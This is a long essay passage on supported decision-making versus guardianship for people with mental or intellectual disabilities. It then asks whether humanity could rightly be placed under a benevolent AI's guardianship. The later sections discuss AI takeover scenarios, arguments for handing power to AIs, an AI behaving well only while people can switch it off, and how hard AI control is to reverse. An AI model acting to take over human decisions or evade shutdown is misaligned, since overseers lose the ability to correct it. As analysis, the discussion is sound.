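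Quality of life may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the interviews the review covers, no patient mentioned it. They talked about understanding their illness, being treated with respect and having more control, but only three studies measured knowledge and only two measured independence or control.

The review also contains some warnings. After staff on one psychiatric intensive care unit introduced joint planning, they locked patients up alone a third as often, but for much longer each time, though in a less restrictive room. In another study, patients with a joint crisis plan, which patients and staff write together, experienced fewer coercive measures overall and shorter physical restraint, but more isolation, although the difference in isolation was not statistically significant. Both results suggest that staff who give up one form of coercion may use more of another. Plans also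 fail if staff ignore them. In one audit, 4 of 13 people admitted to hospital with a joint crisis plan experienced coercion they had explicitly asked staff not to use. One patient felt less independent after writing an advance agreement, because it made clear how much power professionals had over admissions.

### A French trial of advance directives

Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) ran one of the strongest tests of support, reported in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*. They recruited 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been admitted to hospital involuntarily within the past year. They randomly chose 196 to be offered help with a psychiatric advance directive, which covered early signs of relapse and ways of coping as well as treatment. The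 help came from peer workers, who had been psychiatric patients themselves and had trained to support others. The other 198 were told about directives and could write one, but did not meet a peer worker from the study.

Over the next year, doctors compulsorily admitted 27.0 per cent of the first group and 39.9 per cent of the second. That is about one person fewer for every eight who received the offer, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 percentage points. Similar shares of the two groups went into hospital at all (35.7 and 39.9 per cent), so the offer seems to have changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. People in the first group also reported slightly milder symptoms, more empowerment and better recovery, but no clear gain in quality of life. These self-reports are less reliable than the admission figures because about a third of the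 participants missed the final interview.

It is unclear how the offer worked. Only 107 of the 196 people wrote a directive, 29 used one in a crisis, and staff followed it in 22 cases. Yet the difference in compulsory admissions was about 25 people. To explain that difference alone, the directives would have had to prevent a compulsory admission almost every time somebody used one. It seems more likely that talking to a peer worker, or learning to recognise a relapse early, also helped.

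Tinland and colleagues chose peer workers partly because they thought health professionals were more likely to exert undue influence. In earlier trials, however, directives had reduced compulsory admissions more clearly when health professionals helped write them than when researchers or patient advocates did. A hospital may take a directive more seriously if its own staff helped write it. The French trial suggests that helpers independent of the treatment team can succeed too, but it did not compare peers with professionals.

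The psychiatrists in the trial knew which patients were in which group, which may have affected their decisions about admission. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not give informed consent and anyone under the stricter of France's two levels of guardianship. Their result is good evidence about people who can plan for a crisis while they are well, but the dispute over guardianship is mostly about people who would not have qualified for the trial.

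### Intellectual disability and dementia

Research on intellectual disability relies much more on interviews and observation. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) covers 81 papers, of which 69 were purely qualitative and only 11 dealt explicitly with supported decision-making. Qualitative studies are good at showing how helpers behave, but they cannot establish how common the behaviour is or which arrangement has better results.

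The people with intellectual disabilities in these studies wanted to make decisions and to have help with them. Many felt that others underestimated them or pressed them towards a particular answer. Relatives tended to judge a choice by their own values, and tried to redirect the person if they disapproved. Relatives were also some of the person's strongest allies, and in one study they challenged support workers' decisions about moving older people into geriatric care. Paid staff tried harder to stay neutral, but staff shortages, regulations and worries about safety limited what they could do.

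In one survey, parents and staff reported supporting adults with intellectual disabilities in choosing contraception, but the adults rarely had the final say. The respondents presumably believed what they reported, so asking supporters whether they provide support is a risky way to measure it.

Trial projects have been small. In Australia, researchers developed the La Trobe framework to train supporters, and three of the papers in the review describe its use. In Israel, parents of adults with intellectual disabilities considered supported decision-making unrealistic because they did not believe their adult children could make decisions. The adults themselves were unsure about it but liked the idea of discussing their options. In the United States, independent evaluators of the Nonotuck pilot project concluded that supported decision-making had not led to any abuse, neglect or financial exploitation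 of participants. This is encouraging, but a pilot project has staff and evaluators who monitor participants, and most families do not.

Even less is known about supporting people with dementia. In 2022, Whitlatch and Diller wrote in *Supported Decision-Making* that nobody had systematically studied what support people with dementia need to make decisions. Most of the older people in American pilot programs had intellectual disabilities. The programs also relied on the assumption that people get better at deciding with practice, but someone with dementia may be losing the ability after sixty years of making decisions.

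Whitlatch and Diller describe one woman who moved from guardianship to support. Dolores, a retired translator in her eighties, had fallen behind with her rent in Washington. Her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed a guardian or conservator, and she agreed because she was afraid of losing her home. In 2018 she became the first older adult in the city to have a guardianship ended in favour of supported decision-making. She already knew which relatives, church members and agencies to ask for help. Her case suggests that some guardianships are unnecessary, but we can learn little from it about people with advanced dementia.

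### Why comparisons with guardianship are weak

Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making*, reviewed the research on support as an alternative to guardianship. They found almost no evidence about how people in supported relationships reach decisions, how good those decisions are, or how the relationship affects the person. They thought support could empower people but could also leave them more open to manipulation, coercion or abuse. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, could still cite only a few pilot studies of people with intellectual disabilities.

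Comparing supported decision-making fairly with guardianship would be difficult. People who join a pilot have chosen to do so and usually have somebody willing to help them, while people under guardianship are more likely to have severe impairments or nobody they trust. If the pilot group is happier, the reason may be their friends or their milder disabilities. A randomised trial would solve this problem, but ethics committees would not let researchers choose at random who loses the right to sign a contract. Researchers could instead follow people before and after a change in the law, as in Peru or Ireland, but they would need good records of guardianship, which few American states have.

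*Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* (Membrives‐Barniol, Carbó‐Carreté and Guàrdia‐Olmos, August 2026) tested a questionnaire on 510 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Catalonia, 57 per cent of whom were under guardianship. Those under guardianship reported fewer opportunities to make decisions, after the researchers allowed for degree of disability, education and living arrangements. Guardians may have taken those opportunities away, or courts may have appointed guardians for people who already had few. The study cannot separate these explanations because the participants came from services that agreed to take part and were questioned only once.

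The Catalan study also found that people who reported more available support tended to report fewer opportunities to decide, with a very strong correlation (−0.85) between the two scales. People with greater needs probably receive more help and fewer choices, which may explain much of this. But a service can also provide someone with many helpers and still leave them very little to decide.

Kohn also objects that scholars describe guardianship as judges and guardians practise it, with all its failures, but describe support as it ought to be. On paper, many American guardians must now use substituted judgment, and every state allows limited guardianship. Kohn would place guardianship and support on one scale, from decisions made without anyone else's influence to decisions others control completely. On that scale, a bad supporter could have more control than a good guardian. She concedes that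 courts rarely use limited guardianship and that many guardians probably do not involve the person meaningfully. Critics are right to judge guardianship by this record, but they should also judge support by how it works in practice.

### How help turns into control

In paragraph 22 of the General Comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities accepts that people who rely on others to make decisions may face a greater risk of undue influence. It defines undue influence by signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation" between the supporter and the person. In *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, Craigie (2021) calls this definition narrow because it covers only certain kinds of behaviour, most of which involve wrongdoing. A kind and honest supporter can also end up making the person's decisions.

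Supporters can't explain everything, so they have to choose what to include. Kohn points out that a supporter's own views affect which facts seem relevant and which options seem realistic, even if she doesn't mean to influence anyone. Suppose Daniel is thinking of leaving the garage to train as a cook. Ruth believes he would hate a busy kitchen, so she describes the heat and the shouting and doesn't think to ask whether the college gives students extra help. Everything she tells him is true, but he will probably stay at the garage.

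The way a supporter asks a question can matter as much as the facts. Charles Antaki and colleagues, whose work Casey and colleagues review, documented conversations between support workers and residents. Staff often ignored residents' own suggestions, steered them towards a particular answer, or offered a choice while already going ahead with one of the options. For example, a worker might hold out someone's coat while asking whether they would like to go for a walk. In another study, many older people with intellectual disabilities said they had retired because their carers asked them to.

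Supporters can also come to speak for people who could speak for themselves. If Ruth comes to every appointment, Daniel's doctor may find it quicker to talk to her, and Daniel may stop trying to answer. One woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn she feared that if her state passed a law on supported decision-making, doctors and others would listen to her less and expect her to bring a supporter.

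Dependence makes a supporter's influence harder to resist. Someone who relies on one person for meals, lifts and company has a reason to agree with that person even if nobody makes a threat. In an English case that Craigie discusses, a young man with cerebral palsy had to decide about a stay in residential rehabilitation, which his mother strongly opposed. She told the court, "we are one opinion". An expert thought the young man could hardly conceive of being separate from her. The judge found that he was unable or unwilling to disagree with her. The judge held that he lacked capacity because of his brain injury, and avoided deciding whether his mother's influence had removed it.

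In another case, an elderly man named Meyers wanted to live with his son. The High Court found no evidence that the son had forced him, but concluded that the son had used his father's guilt, love and sense of duty to influence him until he could not make a rational decision. Mr Meyers had mental capacity under the 2005 Act, but the court held that he could not make this choice, and the judge took the decision away from him to protect him from his son's control.

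### When influence is undue

Organisations that advise supporters disagree about how much influence is acceptable. Scope, an Australian disability organisation, tells support workers to remain neutral, and to find someone else if they cannot avoid influencing the person. People First, a Scottish advocacy organisation, thinks good supporters should challenge the people they help. Craigie sees a dilemma, because strict neutrality protects disabled people from interference but gives them worse help than other people expect. For example, if a friend asked for advice about taking out a loan, just reading out the terms would be poor help.

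Under an older test for contracts and wills, English courts decide whether one person's influence overbore another's will. A nineteenth-century judge said that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Well-meant influence can fail this test. In *Re T*, a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith the woman had renounced. The Court of Appeal found the mother's influence undue, although she had presumably acted out of sincere belief. The test's weakness is that it allows a great deal of pressure as long as the person is eventually persuaded.

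In contract law, courts can also presume undue influence where one person trusts or depends on another and the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. The stronger party must then prove that they did not abuse their position, usually by showing that the other person had independent legal advice. If Daniel signed his savings over to Ruth, she would have to justify it. The presumption would work well against theft but badly against overprotection. If Ruth wore Daniel down until he agreed to stay with his parents, the result would not look suspicious, but a risk he took against her advice might.

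Craigie proposes a different test, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. A supporter may discuss the options' existing features and how those features relate to what the person cares about. Her influence becomes undue if she adds new considerations, such as threats, rewards or emotional pressure, or if she closes down the discussion. Ruth may tell Daniel he could be lonely in the flat on Sundays, because that is a fact about living there. If she says she will stop visiting him, she has given him a new reason that has nothing to do with the flat.

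This seems the best of the tests for everyday support, because it covers well-meant pressure and still lets Ruth argue with Daniel. It also covers an option she leaves out, since he cannot respond to something he has never heard of. The difficulty is proof, because most of these conversations take place in kitchens and cars, and the person who would have to complain may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

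### Kohn's case against the American statutes

By March 2021, ten US states and the District of Columbia had given legal status to supported decision-making agreements. Kohn argues that most of these laws give new rights to supporters, banks and doctors, and almost none to disabled people. Anybody may already ask a friend for help, and in most of these states the only right disabled people gain is to have supporters keep their information confidential. Disabled people also lose some of their right to sue, because the laws protect banks that rely on an agreement.

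Kohn's most serious objection concerns Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, where supporters may enforce a person's decision without involving the person again. She imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends. The supporter keeps bringing up the friend until, after a quarrel with the friend, the person says he never wants to see him again. The supporter then drops the subject, blocks the friend's number and tells the friend not to visit. The two might have made up within a week, but now the person must notice what has happened and tell the supporter that he has changed his mind. Each step looks like support because the person made a decision and the supporter helped carry it out.

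Whitlatch and Diller reply that exploitation occurs under every arrangement. Guardians steal from people too, especially where courts do not monitor them. Someone who holds a power of attorney may be able to act without the knowledge of the person they represent, whereas a supporter has no authority to make decisions. Whitlatch and Diller see no reason to expect more abuse under support than under the alternatives, but admit that nobody has collected systematic data.

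They are right that a guardian has more power than a supporter. A dishonest guardian can sell a house with his own signature, while a dishonest supporter has to get the owner's signature or lie about what the owner wants. But guardians usually answer to a court, at least in theory, and most supporters answer to nobody. The reply also does not justify the enforcement rules in Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, because a supporter can help someone communicate a decision without having the power to impose it in that person's absence.

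Kohn would rather change guardianship law, as Maine and Washington have, so that no court could take away a decision that someone can make with help. She also wants governments to pay for support and to encourage agreements that have no legal status. These changes would strengthen the person's position without giving the supporter any power. But agreements without legal status may not reassure banks and doctors who might otherwise refuse to deal with a disabled customer or patient, which is partly why advocates wanted formal ones.

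### How well the safeguards work

Having several supporters is the simplest protection. It makes people less isolated, and one supporter may notice what another has left out. Jack, the oncologist with many friends, could arrange this easily. Many older people have outlived their friends or lost touch with their families, and Whitlatch and Diller think they would need paid supporters or trained volunteers, which requires public money. The mix of supporters matters as well as the number, since three relatives who all want Daniel to stay at home protect him less than one relative and a colleague from the garage.

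British Columbia requires a monitor in some cases where a representative helps with routine finances. As of March 2022, no American statute had a similar rule. Monitors are most useful for overseeing money, because bank statements show where it went. They would find it much harder to discover that a supporter had talked someone out of a friendship.

Some laws try to keep unsuitable people from becoming supporters. Alaska does not let people who provide services to the person act as supporters, and the District of Columbia excludes people with certain convictions and anyone an agency has found to have abused, neglected or exploited the person. Kohn thinks such limits are generally too weak, and that legislators have ignored the character and training standards that reformers spent decades adding to guardianship law. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would be hard to apply to families,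 because almost every relative has some stake in where a person lives or what happens to their savings. A ban on relatives would leave many people with no supporter.

The duties that supporters owe vary widely. Texas makes them fiduciaries, who must act loyally and in good faith and avoid conflicts of interest. North Dakota protects them from claims of ordinary negligence. Many advocates oppose fiduciary duties because they might deter volunteers, which is a reasonable fear if relatives could be sued for minor mistakes. A duty of loyalty is easier to meet than a duty never to make mistakes, so legislators could require loyalty and be lenient about mistakes. Someone would still have to enforce the duty of loyalty. A person who needs help to read a lease will probably need help to sue, and their only helper may be the supporter they want to sue.

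The right to end support ought to be the strongest safeguard, since a supporter who can be dismissed has to keep the person's trust, but it does little for someone who has nobody else to turn to. Nevada lets people revoke an agreement by telling the supporter. In Alaska, they need two witnesses or a notary, and must notify the supporter in person, by certified mail or electronically. Kohn points out that some people could not complete such steps, and that a dishonest supporter might keep showing banks a copy of the old agreement. Simpler rules would help, but if Ruth is the only person who can drive Daniel to work, he could still lose his job by dismissing her. A state that wants people to be free to leave a bad supporter therefore has to be able to offer them another.

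Contract law's requirement of independent advice suggests one more protection, a private conversation like the one Jane's doctor could have with her, but with someone who has no stake in the outcome. The person would still make the decision. Requiring this before every shopping trip would be absurd, but an hour's talk is a small burden before someone sells a house, gives away their savings or agrees to sterilisation.

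## Whether humanity resembles a person under guardianship

Courts appoint guardians for particular adults, while the people around them keep their rights. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a conservatorship over everyone, in which an AI far more capable than people takes over their important decisions for their own good. Krook builds on Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, but he assumes that the AI is benevolent and argues that people would still lose something vital.

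### Krook's conservatorship and the Spears case

Krook expects people to bring this about themselves. They already let algorithms choose their music and ask chatbots for legal and medical advice. As the advice improves, people lose more by ignoring it, until deciding anything important alone seems irrational. Institutions that rely on AI will then resist human decisions because they are slower and worse. People would face what he calls a catch-22, in which they either live worse by making their own decisions or obey the AI and live under its control. He thinks no comfort could make up for that control, and compares an AI's contented wards to the "happy slaves" whom American slaveholders described when they defended slavery.

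Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears. A Los Angeles court put her under a temporary conservatorship in February 2008, after two involuntary hospital stays for psychiatric evaluation, and made it indefinite later that year. Her father, Jamie Spears, had authority over her personal life and, at first alongside a lawyer, over her money. Krook describes her father as her conservator for all thirteen years, but a professional conservator took over personal matters in 2019. During the conservatorship, Spears released albums, toured, and performed in Las Vegas for four years. In June 2021 she told the judge that she wanted her life back. She said that her conservators would not let her see a doctor to have a contraceptive device removed, and that she had not known she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. The judge suspended her father as conservator in September and ended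 the conservatorship in November.

Krook thinks the Spears case shows how disempowering it is when someone else makes all your decisions, even in your own interest. The case is a poor test of that claim, because many of the fans who campaigned for Spears doubted that she needed a conservator at all, and her estate paid her father a salary. The fans may have been angry because a capable woman had a guardian with a conflict of interest. Krook needs a case in which the ward decides badly and a selfless guardian who decides well still wrongs the ward. The Spears case is better evidence of how a ward gets free. She needed a judge with power over her father, a lawyer she had chosen, and a public that was free to protest.

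### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects AI to become just as capable and thinks people should let it make most high-stakes decisions. The essay is a personal guest post written during a stay at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons. Developers can design AIs to be compassionate and honest, whereas evolution was indifferent to whether people were. Superintelligent AIs would judge difficult factual questions better. They would also think fast enough to keep up with a world they were changing. The essay favours AIs that keep re-examining their moral views over AIs that preserve today's views. Almost every past society persecuted some group or fought needless wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to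 avoid serious moral error.

The essay does not recommend handing over power now. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, do philosophy well, hold stable preferences and are willing to revise their values for good reasons. The AIs should also have done well at lesser tasks, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog gives three answers to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. The first is that most future minds may be digital, in which case keeping all power in human hands would exclude far more beings than a handover would. The second is that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The third is that voting may matter only because it tends to produce good decisions. We already elect representatives, we do not let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know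 nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop.

The comparisons with elections and medicine leave out how people keep control. Voters can dismiss a representative. Scientists choose which cancer drugs to develop, but patients can refuse to take them. If humanity could dismiss its AIs or refuse their plans, they would be closer to lawyers or doctors than to guardians.

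The point about digital minds is more serious, but it would not make humans wards. If AIs can suffer and have interests of their own, they may deserve political rights. Humans might then lose votes to them, but like other outvoted citizens, they could still speak, find allies and try again. However, software can copy itself, so anyone with enough computers could create a majority. A rule of one mind, one vote would need limits on who may create voters.

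### The guardianship argument in premises

Neither writer sets out the argument for an AI guardian step by step. In outline, it runs:

1. AI makes major collective decisions much better than people do, or soon will.
2. If someone decides much worse than an available alternative, it is right to put them in that alternative's care.
3. The AI would serve the good of the people in its care.
4. So it is right to put humanity in the AI's care.

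Krook comes close to accepting all of this. He writes that an AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over, because people would make worse decisions, and objects only that the loss of freedom outweighs every benefit. But most people would give up some freedom to prevent a famine. Krook doesn't need to rely only on this objection, because the premises are open to doubt.

### Does AI decide better?

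AI has already surpassed people at some of the hardest problems with a clear goal. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It would therefore be rash to assume that people will stay better than AI at forecasting droughts or designing a tax that raises a given sum.

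In mathematics, though, everyone agreed in advance what would count as success. When several countries divide a river's water in a drought, an AI may predict the flow better than any ministry and work out what each division would cost. The governments would still have to choose between saving a valley's old orchards and keeping water cheap in the city. Two governments with the same perfect forecast could choose differently without either being mistaken.

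Bentham's Bulldog would reply that people reason badly about ends as well as means. This is partly right, since slaveholders relied on false beliefs and self-serving arguments, many of which a more impartial thinker would have seen through. The essay suggests testing AIs with philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether an AI does better than the best humans. But it also predicts that the right moral view will look "bizarre and alien" and that most people will ignore it. When an AI reaches a conclusion that its examiners find appalling, they will have no independent way to tell whether it is right. Mathematicians can check a surprising proof line by line even if they could never have found it, but nobody yet has a comparable way to check a surprising claim about which lives are worth creating.

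Choosing the wrong ends could do great harm, as the essay's example shows. On one theory of population ethics, a world is better the more total welfare it contains. On another, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. An AI that followed the total theory might fill the universe with lives that are barely worth living, which would be a disaster on the critical-level theory. Humans are unlikely to make that mistake on the same scale, because they are much worse at achieving their aims. So even if AI is better at finding means, it does not follow that it should choose the ends.

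### Is deciding worse enough?

Modern guardianship law gives little support to the premise about deciding worse than an available alternative. Under the functional test, a person only has to be able to make the decision. It does not matter whether somebody else would choose better, because somebody nearly always would. Nora's surgeon probably makes better medical decisions than most of his patients, but he is still not allowed to operate on those who understand the operation and refuse it.

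Suppose a woman chooses well in 70 decisions out of 100, and an adviser would choose well in 90. No court measures people like this, but the example shows how comparative and threshold rules differ. A comparative rule might make her a ward whenever someone else would do at least 15 points better, so she would lose her freedom. A threshold rule might make her a ward only if she chose well in fewer than 50, so she would stay free and make 20 more bad choices than the adviser would.

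The comparative rule has the strange result that the woman becomes a ward when the adviser arrives, although nothing about her has changed. Her neighbour, who chooses well 80 times in 100, remains free at first, but becomes a ward too if the adviser improves from 90 to 99. As AI improved, more and more people would lose the right to decide under such a rule, even though they were deciding as well as they ever had.

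In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, David Estlund compares political rule by the wise with paternalism towards individuals, and argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge in either case. But he thinks taking over is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and another would do enough better, which may be why adults can govern children in ways they cannot govern one another. The woman who chooses well 70 times in 100 does worse than her adviser but may not be incompetent, so on Estlund's view the gap alone would not make her a ward.

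In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal society in which everyone can have safe genetic enhancements that improve health and intelligence, but many people refuse them because they distrust the evidence. Bognar thinks the refusals are irrational, but he also thinks that a state that treated these people as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon resort to coercion.

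A threshold also fits a plausible account of why people have a right to decide. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that someone has a claim against being overruled for their own good if they can be responsible for their decisions. Giving valid consent requires less, only the capacity to value things. Neither capacity depends on what anyone else can do, so an AI that chose better than everyone would leave people as able to value things and take responsibility as before.

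But a decision can also become too hard for people who used to manage it. Bromwich and Millum describe Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia. He knows what giving blood involves, has done it for years, and is proud to help others. He could also join an early trial of a cancer drug. However often the doctors explain that the trial is mainly to find out what the drug does to the body, he remains convinced that the drug will cure him. It seems right to let him give blood, but not to leave the decision about the trial entirely to him. His abilities are the same in both cases, and only the difficulty of the decision differs.

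Advanced AI could make many collective decisions harder in this way. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that a cognitively enhanced majority could restrict other people's liberties on the same grounds people now use to restrict those of adults they consider incompetent. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) raises the similar possibility that vastly more capable beings might claim a right to set up political systems too complex for us to take part in, as adults do with children. If a parliament had to vote on a treaty about controlling superintelligent AI, and no member could follow its terms after every effort to explain them, the parliament would be in much the same position as Medhi facing the drug trial.

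This is the best argument for stewardship, and I see no way to dismiss it for every decision.

It supports something much narrower than rule by AI, though. A court that finds Medhi unable to decide about the trial leaves him free to give blood. Similarly, people might have to let an AI respond to a cyberattack that unfolds in milliseconds but still be able to decide how to tax inheritance or what schools should teach. Complexity is also partly a choice. Before concluding that the members were unfit to vote, the Canadian coalition that compared support to a ramp would ask for a treaty they could read. That may be impossible if rival states gain an advantage from arrangements nobody understands. The states would then have to agree to limit those arrangements.

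### Would the AI serve its wards?

The AI that Bentham's Bulldog recommends would differ from a guardian because it would pursue what is best for all minds, most of which might be digital. In *Eve*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the power to decide for people who cannot decide for themselves exists only for their own benefit. A guardian who gave a ward's savings to famine relief would betray the ward, even though the gift might do a great deal of good. A defender of the essay can answer that distant galaxies never belonged to humanity. That is fair, but it means the defender needs a different argument to justify what the AI does with them.

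Even if developers meant an AI to serve people, the people would need to know that it did. Bentham's Bulldog would look for consistently good behaviour in situations where the AI could misbehave, and for evidence from research into its internal workings. The essay adds that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved the problem or be dead. Good behaviour is limited evidence, however, because an AI might behave well only while people can switch it off.

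*Authority and Expertise*, an article on whether experts should rule, points out that if people obey an expert to make up for their own unreliability, obeying must not expose them to very similar problems. People who cannot judge a water treaty would have to judge which AI to trust and whether its makers had biased it, and they might be no better at that. Choosing a good doctor is easier than practising medicine, but patients have the help of licensing boards, second opinions and the freedom to leave. Humanity under AI stewardship might have none of these.

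### A guardian with no court above it

A guardian's power comes from a judge, who can demand an accounting and replace the guardian. Many American courts supervise guardians badly, but Britney Spears regained her freedom because her father, as her conservator, could not overrule the judge. If an AI had the final say over every major decision, nobody would have the authority to overrule or replace it.

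As substitutes, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it takes effect, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. The essay also says that if the handover comes early, there should be a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. It argues that power is not obviously riskier in AI hands than in human hands, since people too have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

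Requiring several AIs to agree would help if one company had biased its own system, but it would help less with mistakes the AIs shared from similar training. The legal process has a deeper problem because, according to the essay, a full handover would eventually give AIs control of the legal system, so AI judges would decide whether people had validly voted to remove them. Human judges also rule on the limits of their own power, and this works tolerably well, partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers could stop cooperating with a court that went too far. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, people lose that kind of leverage once institutions no longer need their work.

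AI control is therefore harder to reverse than human control. People can hand power to an AI later, but once they have, they can recover it only if the AI allows them to or something outside its control forces it to give the power back. Waiting also has risks, since a nuclear war would be irreversible, and Bentham's Bulldog is right to count them. But those risks are a reason to prevent nuclear war, which takes much less than handing over everything.

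People could also keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make him play worse. The woman with the adviser might also do worse if she kept a veto. Suppose she follows the adviser in 80 decisions out of 100 and makes her own choice in the other 20. If each of them does as well as usual, she ends up with 86 good decisions (72 from the adviser and 14 of her own), compared with 90 if the adviser made them all. In the worst case, the adviser was right and she was wrong all 20 times, and she ends up with 70, the same as if she had decided everything alone.

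On these figures, her veto loses her between 4 and 20 good decisions, but it protects her if the adviser is dishonest or mistaken about what she wants. A beginner gets no such protection from a veto over Carlsen's moves, because everybody knows that he is trying to win and what winning means.

### Billions of wards who disagree

A guardian can try to find out what one person wants, but humanity is made up of people who want different things. Bognar makes a similar point about a divided public, remarking that "society" is not a unified entity. If an AI gives a city more of a river's water and farmers less, it is taking the city's side in a dispute rather than protecting a person from her own mistakes.

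Governments take sides every day, and an AI might do it more fairly. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there are no objective moral truths, the AI should act like a parliament of moral theories. If half of humanity would accept the total theory of population after ideal reflection, that theory would get half the seats. This is better than letting one theory rule, but the seats would depend on a forecast of what people would think rather than on their votes. When a human government favors the city over the farmers, the farmers can campaign against it at the next election, which is part of what makes losing acceptable.

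Guardianship also requires a finding about each individual. A judge could not reasonably declare everyone in a town incapable because the town was badly run, and finding people incapable because they are human would resemble the old status approach. A defender of stewardship can reply that the failure is collective, since thousands of competent fishermen can destroy a fishery that all of them want to keep. That is true, but the usual remedy is a quota, not guardianship. Similarly, when a company's directors are deadlocked, a court may appoint a receiver to run the business temporarily, without suggesting that the directors cannot manage their own lives. A temporary receiver for one failing institution is a better model for AI than a guardian for humanity.

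### Choices that harm other people

Much of the harm from human decisions falls on others. Wars kill people who did not choose them, and Bentham's Bulldog worries most about wild animals and digital minds, which have no say. Guardianship, by contrast, was designed to protect wards from their own choices. John Stuart Mill made the same distinction in a principle that Cholbi (2016) discusses: people may restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others, but not merely for that person's own good.

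Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. If that holds up generally, a government might ban human driving to protect pedestrians, much as it bans drunk driving. Krook also imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is a rainy night. If the roads are empty and only the owner is at risk, pedestrians' safety cannot justify the refusal.

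Harm to others is a stronger argument for stewardship than human incompetence, because nobody has a right to make others suffer by governing badly. But the law usually deals with such harm through limits that apply to everyone, an approach even the UN committee accepts. A man who assaults his neighbour may go to prison, but he is not given a guardian to make his medical decisions. An AI limited to blocking a nuclear launch, or enforcing a ban on cruelty to digital minds, would need far less power than a steward.

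Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would pass such bans, since even people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop. An AI that imposed a ban against most people's will would be acting like a foreign power that intervenes to stop a massacre. Such an intervention might be justified if the harm were grave and the evidence clear, but it would not entitle the foreign power to govern the country afterwards.

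### Losing the ability to govern

Wards seldom regain their rights, perhaps partly because they get so little practice in using them. Krook compares skills to muscles, which waste away without exercise, and expects people to lose the ability to think critically and make decisions as AI does more of both. Research on people who use AI at work gives this prediction some early support. Spears had a career to return to, and friends and lawyers who had never been wards, but after fifty years of AI stewardship there might be nobody left who had negotiated a treaty or run a central bank.

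People often give up skills without regret. Few sailors now navigate by the stars, for example. An AI could also teach people to govern and leave them some decisions to practise on. Bentham's Bulldog points out that every generation eventually hands power to the next, whose values it may not share.

Navigation is a bad comparison, because people can replace a faulty satellite system without knowing how to read the stars, but they need political judgement to replace a bad ruler. Practice would help more, as long as it included decisions that mattered. But a steward meant to get the best results has a reason to keep the most important decisions for itself. Parents face the same temptation, and usually give in less as their children grow up, because they expect the children to catch up with them. An AI that kept improving would not expect people to catch up.

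### The "sacred trust" and its rejection

Governments have tried guardianship over whole peoples. After the First World War, the Allies divided Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces among themselves as "mandates". Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919) described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation" and assigned their tutelage to "advanced nations". The ruling powers had to send annual reports to a commission in Geneva, which could question the powers but not dismiss them.

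The Covenant required the wishes of the former Ottoman communities to be a principal consideration in choosing who would supervise them. An American commission travelled through Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule. France received the mandate anyway and took Damascus by force in 1920. Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the trustees of the Pacific island of Nauru, mined its phosphate to supply their own farmers with cheap fertiliser. Iraq became independent in 1932, but South Africa kept control of South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990.

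In December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, its declaration on colonial independence, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The resolution stated that all peoples have the right to self-determination, and that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The delegates knew that this could go badly. The Congo had become independent from Belgium that June with fewer than thirty university graduates, and its army had mutinied within a week. The Assembly still rejected readiness as a condition, rather than asking for a fairer test of it, much as the UN committee would later reject tests of mental capacity.

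A defender of AI stewardship can say that the mandates failed because the trustees were greedy and held racist beliefs about the people they ruled. Their supposed superiority was largely a fiction, whereas an AI's might be real, and an AI would have no farmers to supply with fertiliser. This is a good reply, since the mandates do not prove that a wise and selfless trustee is impossible. But they show that a duty of care written into a treaty helps little when the trustee also decides whether it has fulfilled the duty and when the wards are ready to leave. The colonial powers often sincerely believed that they were ruling for the good of others, so an AI's sincerity would not be enough either.

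### Disabled people as a metaphor

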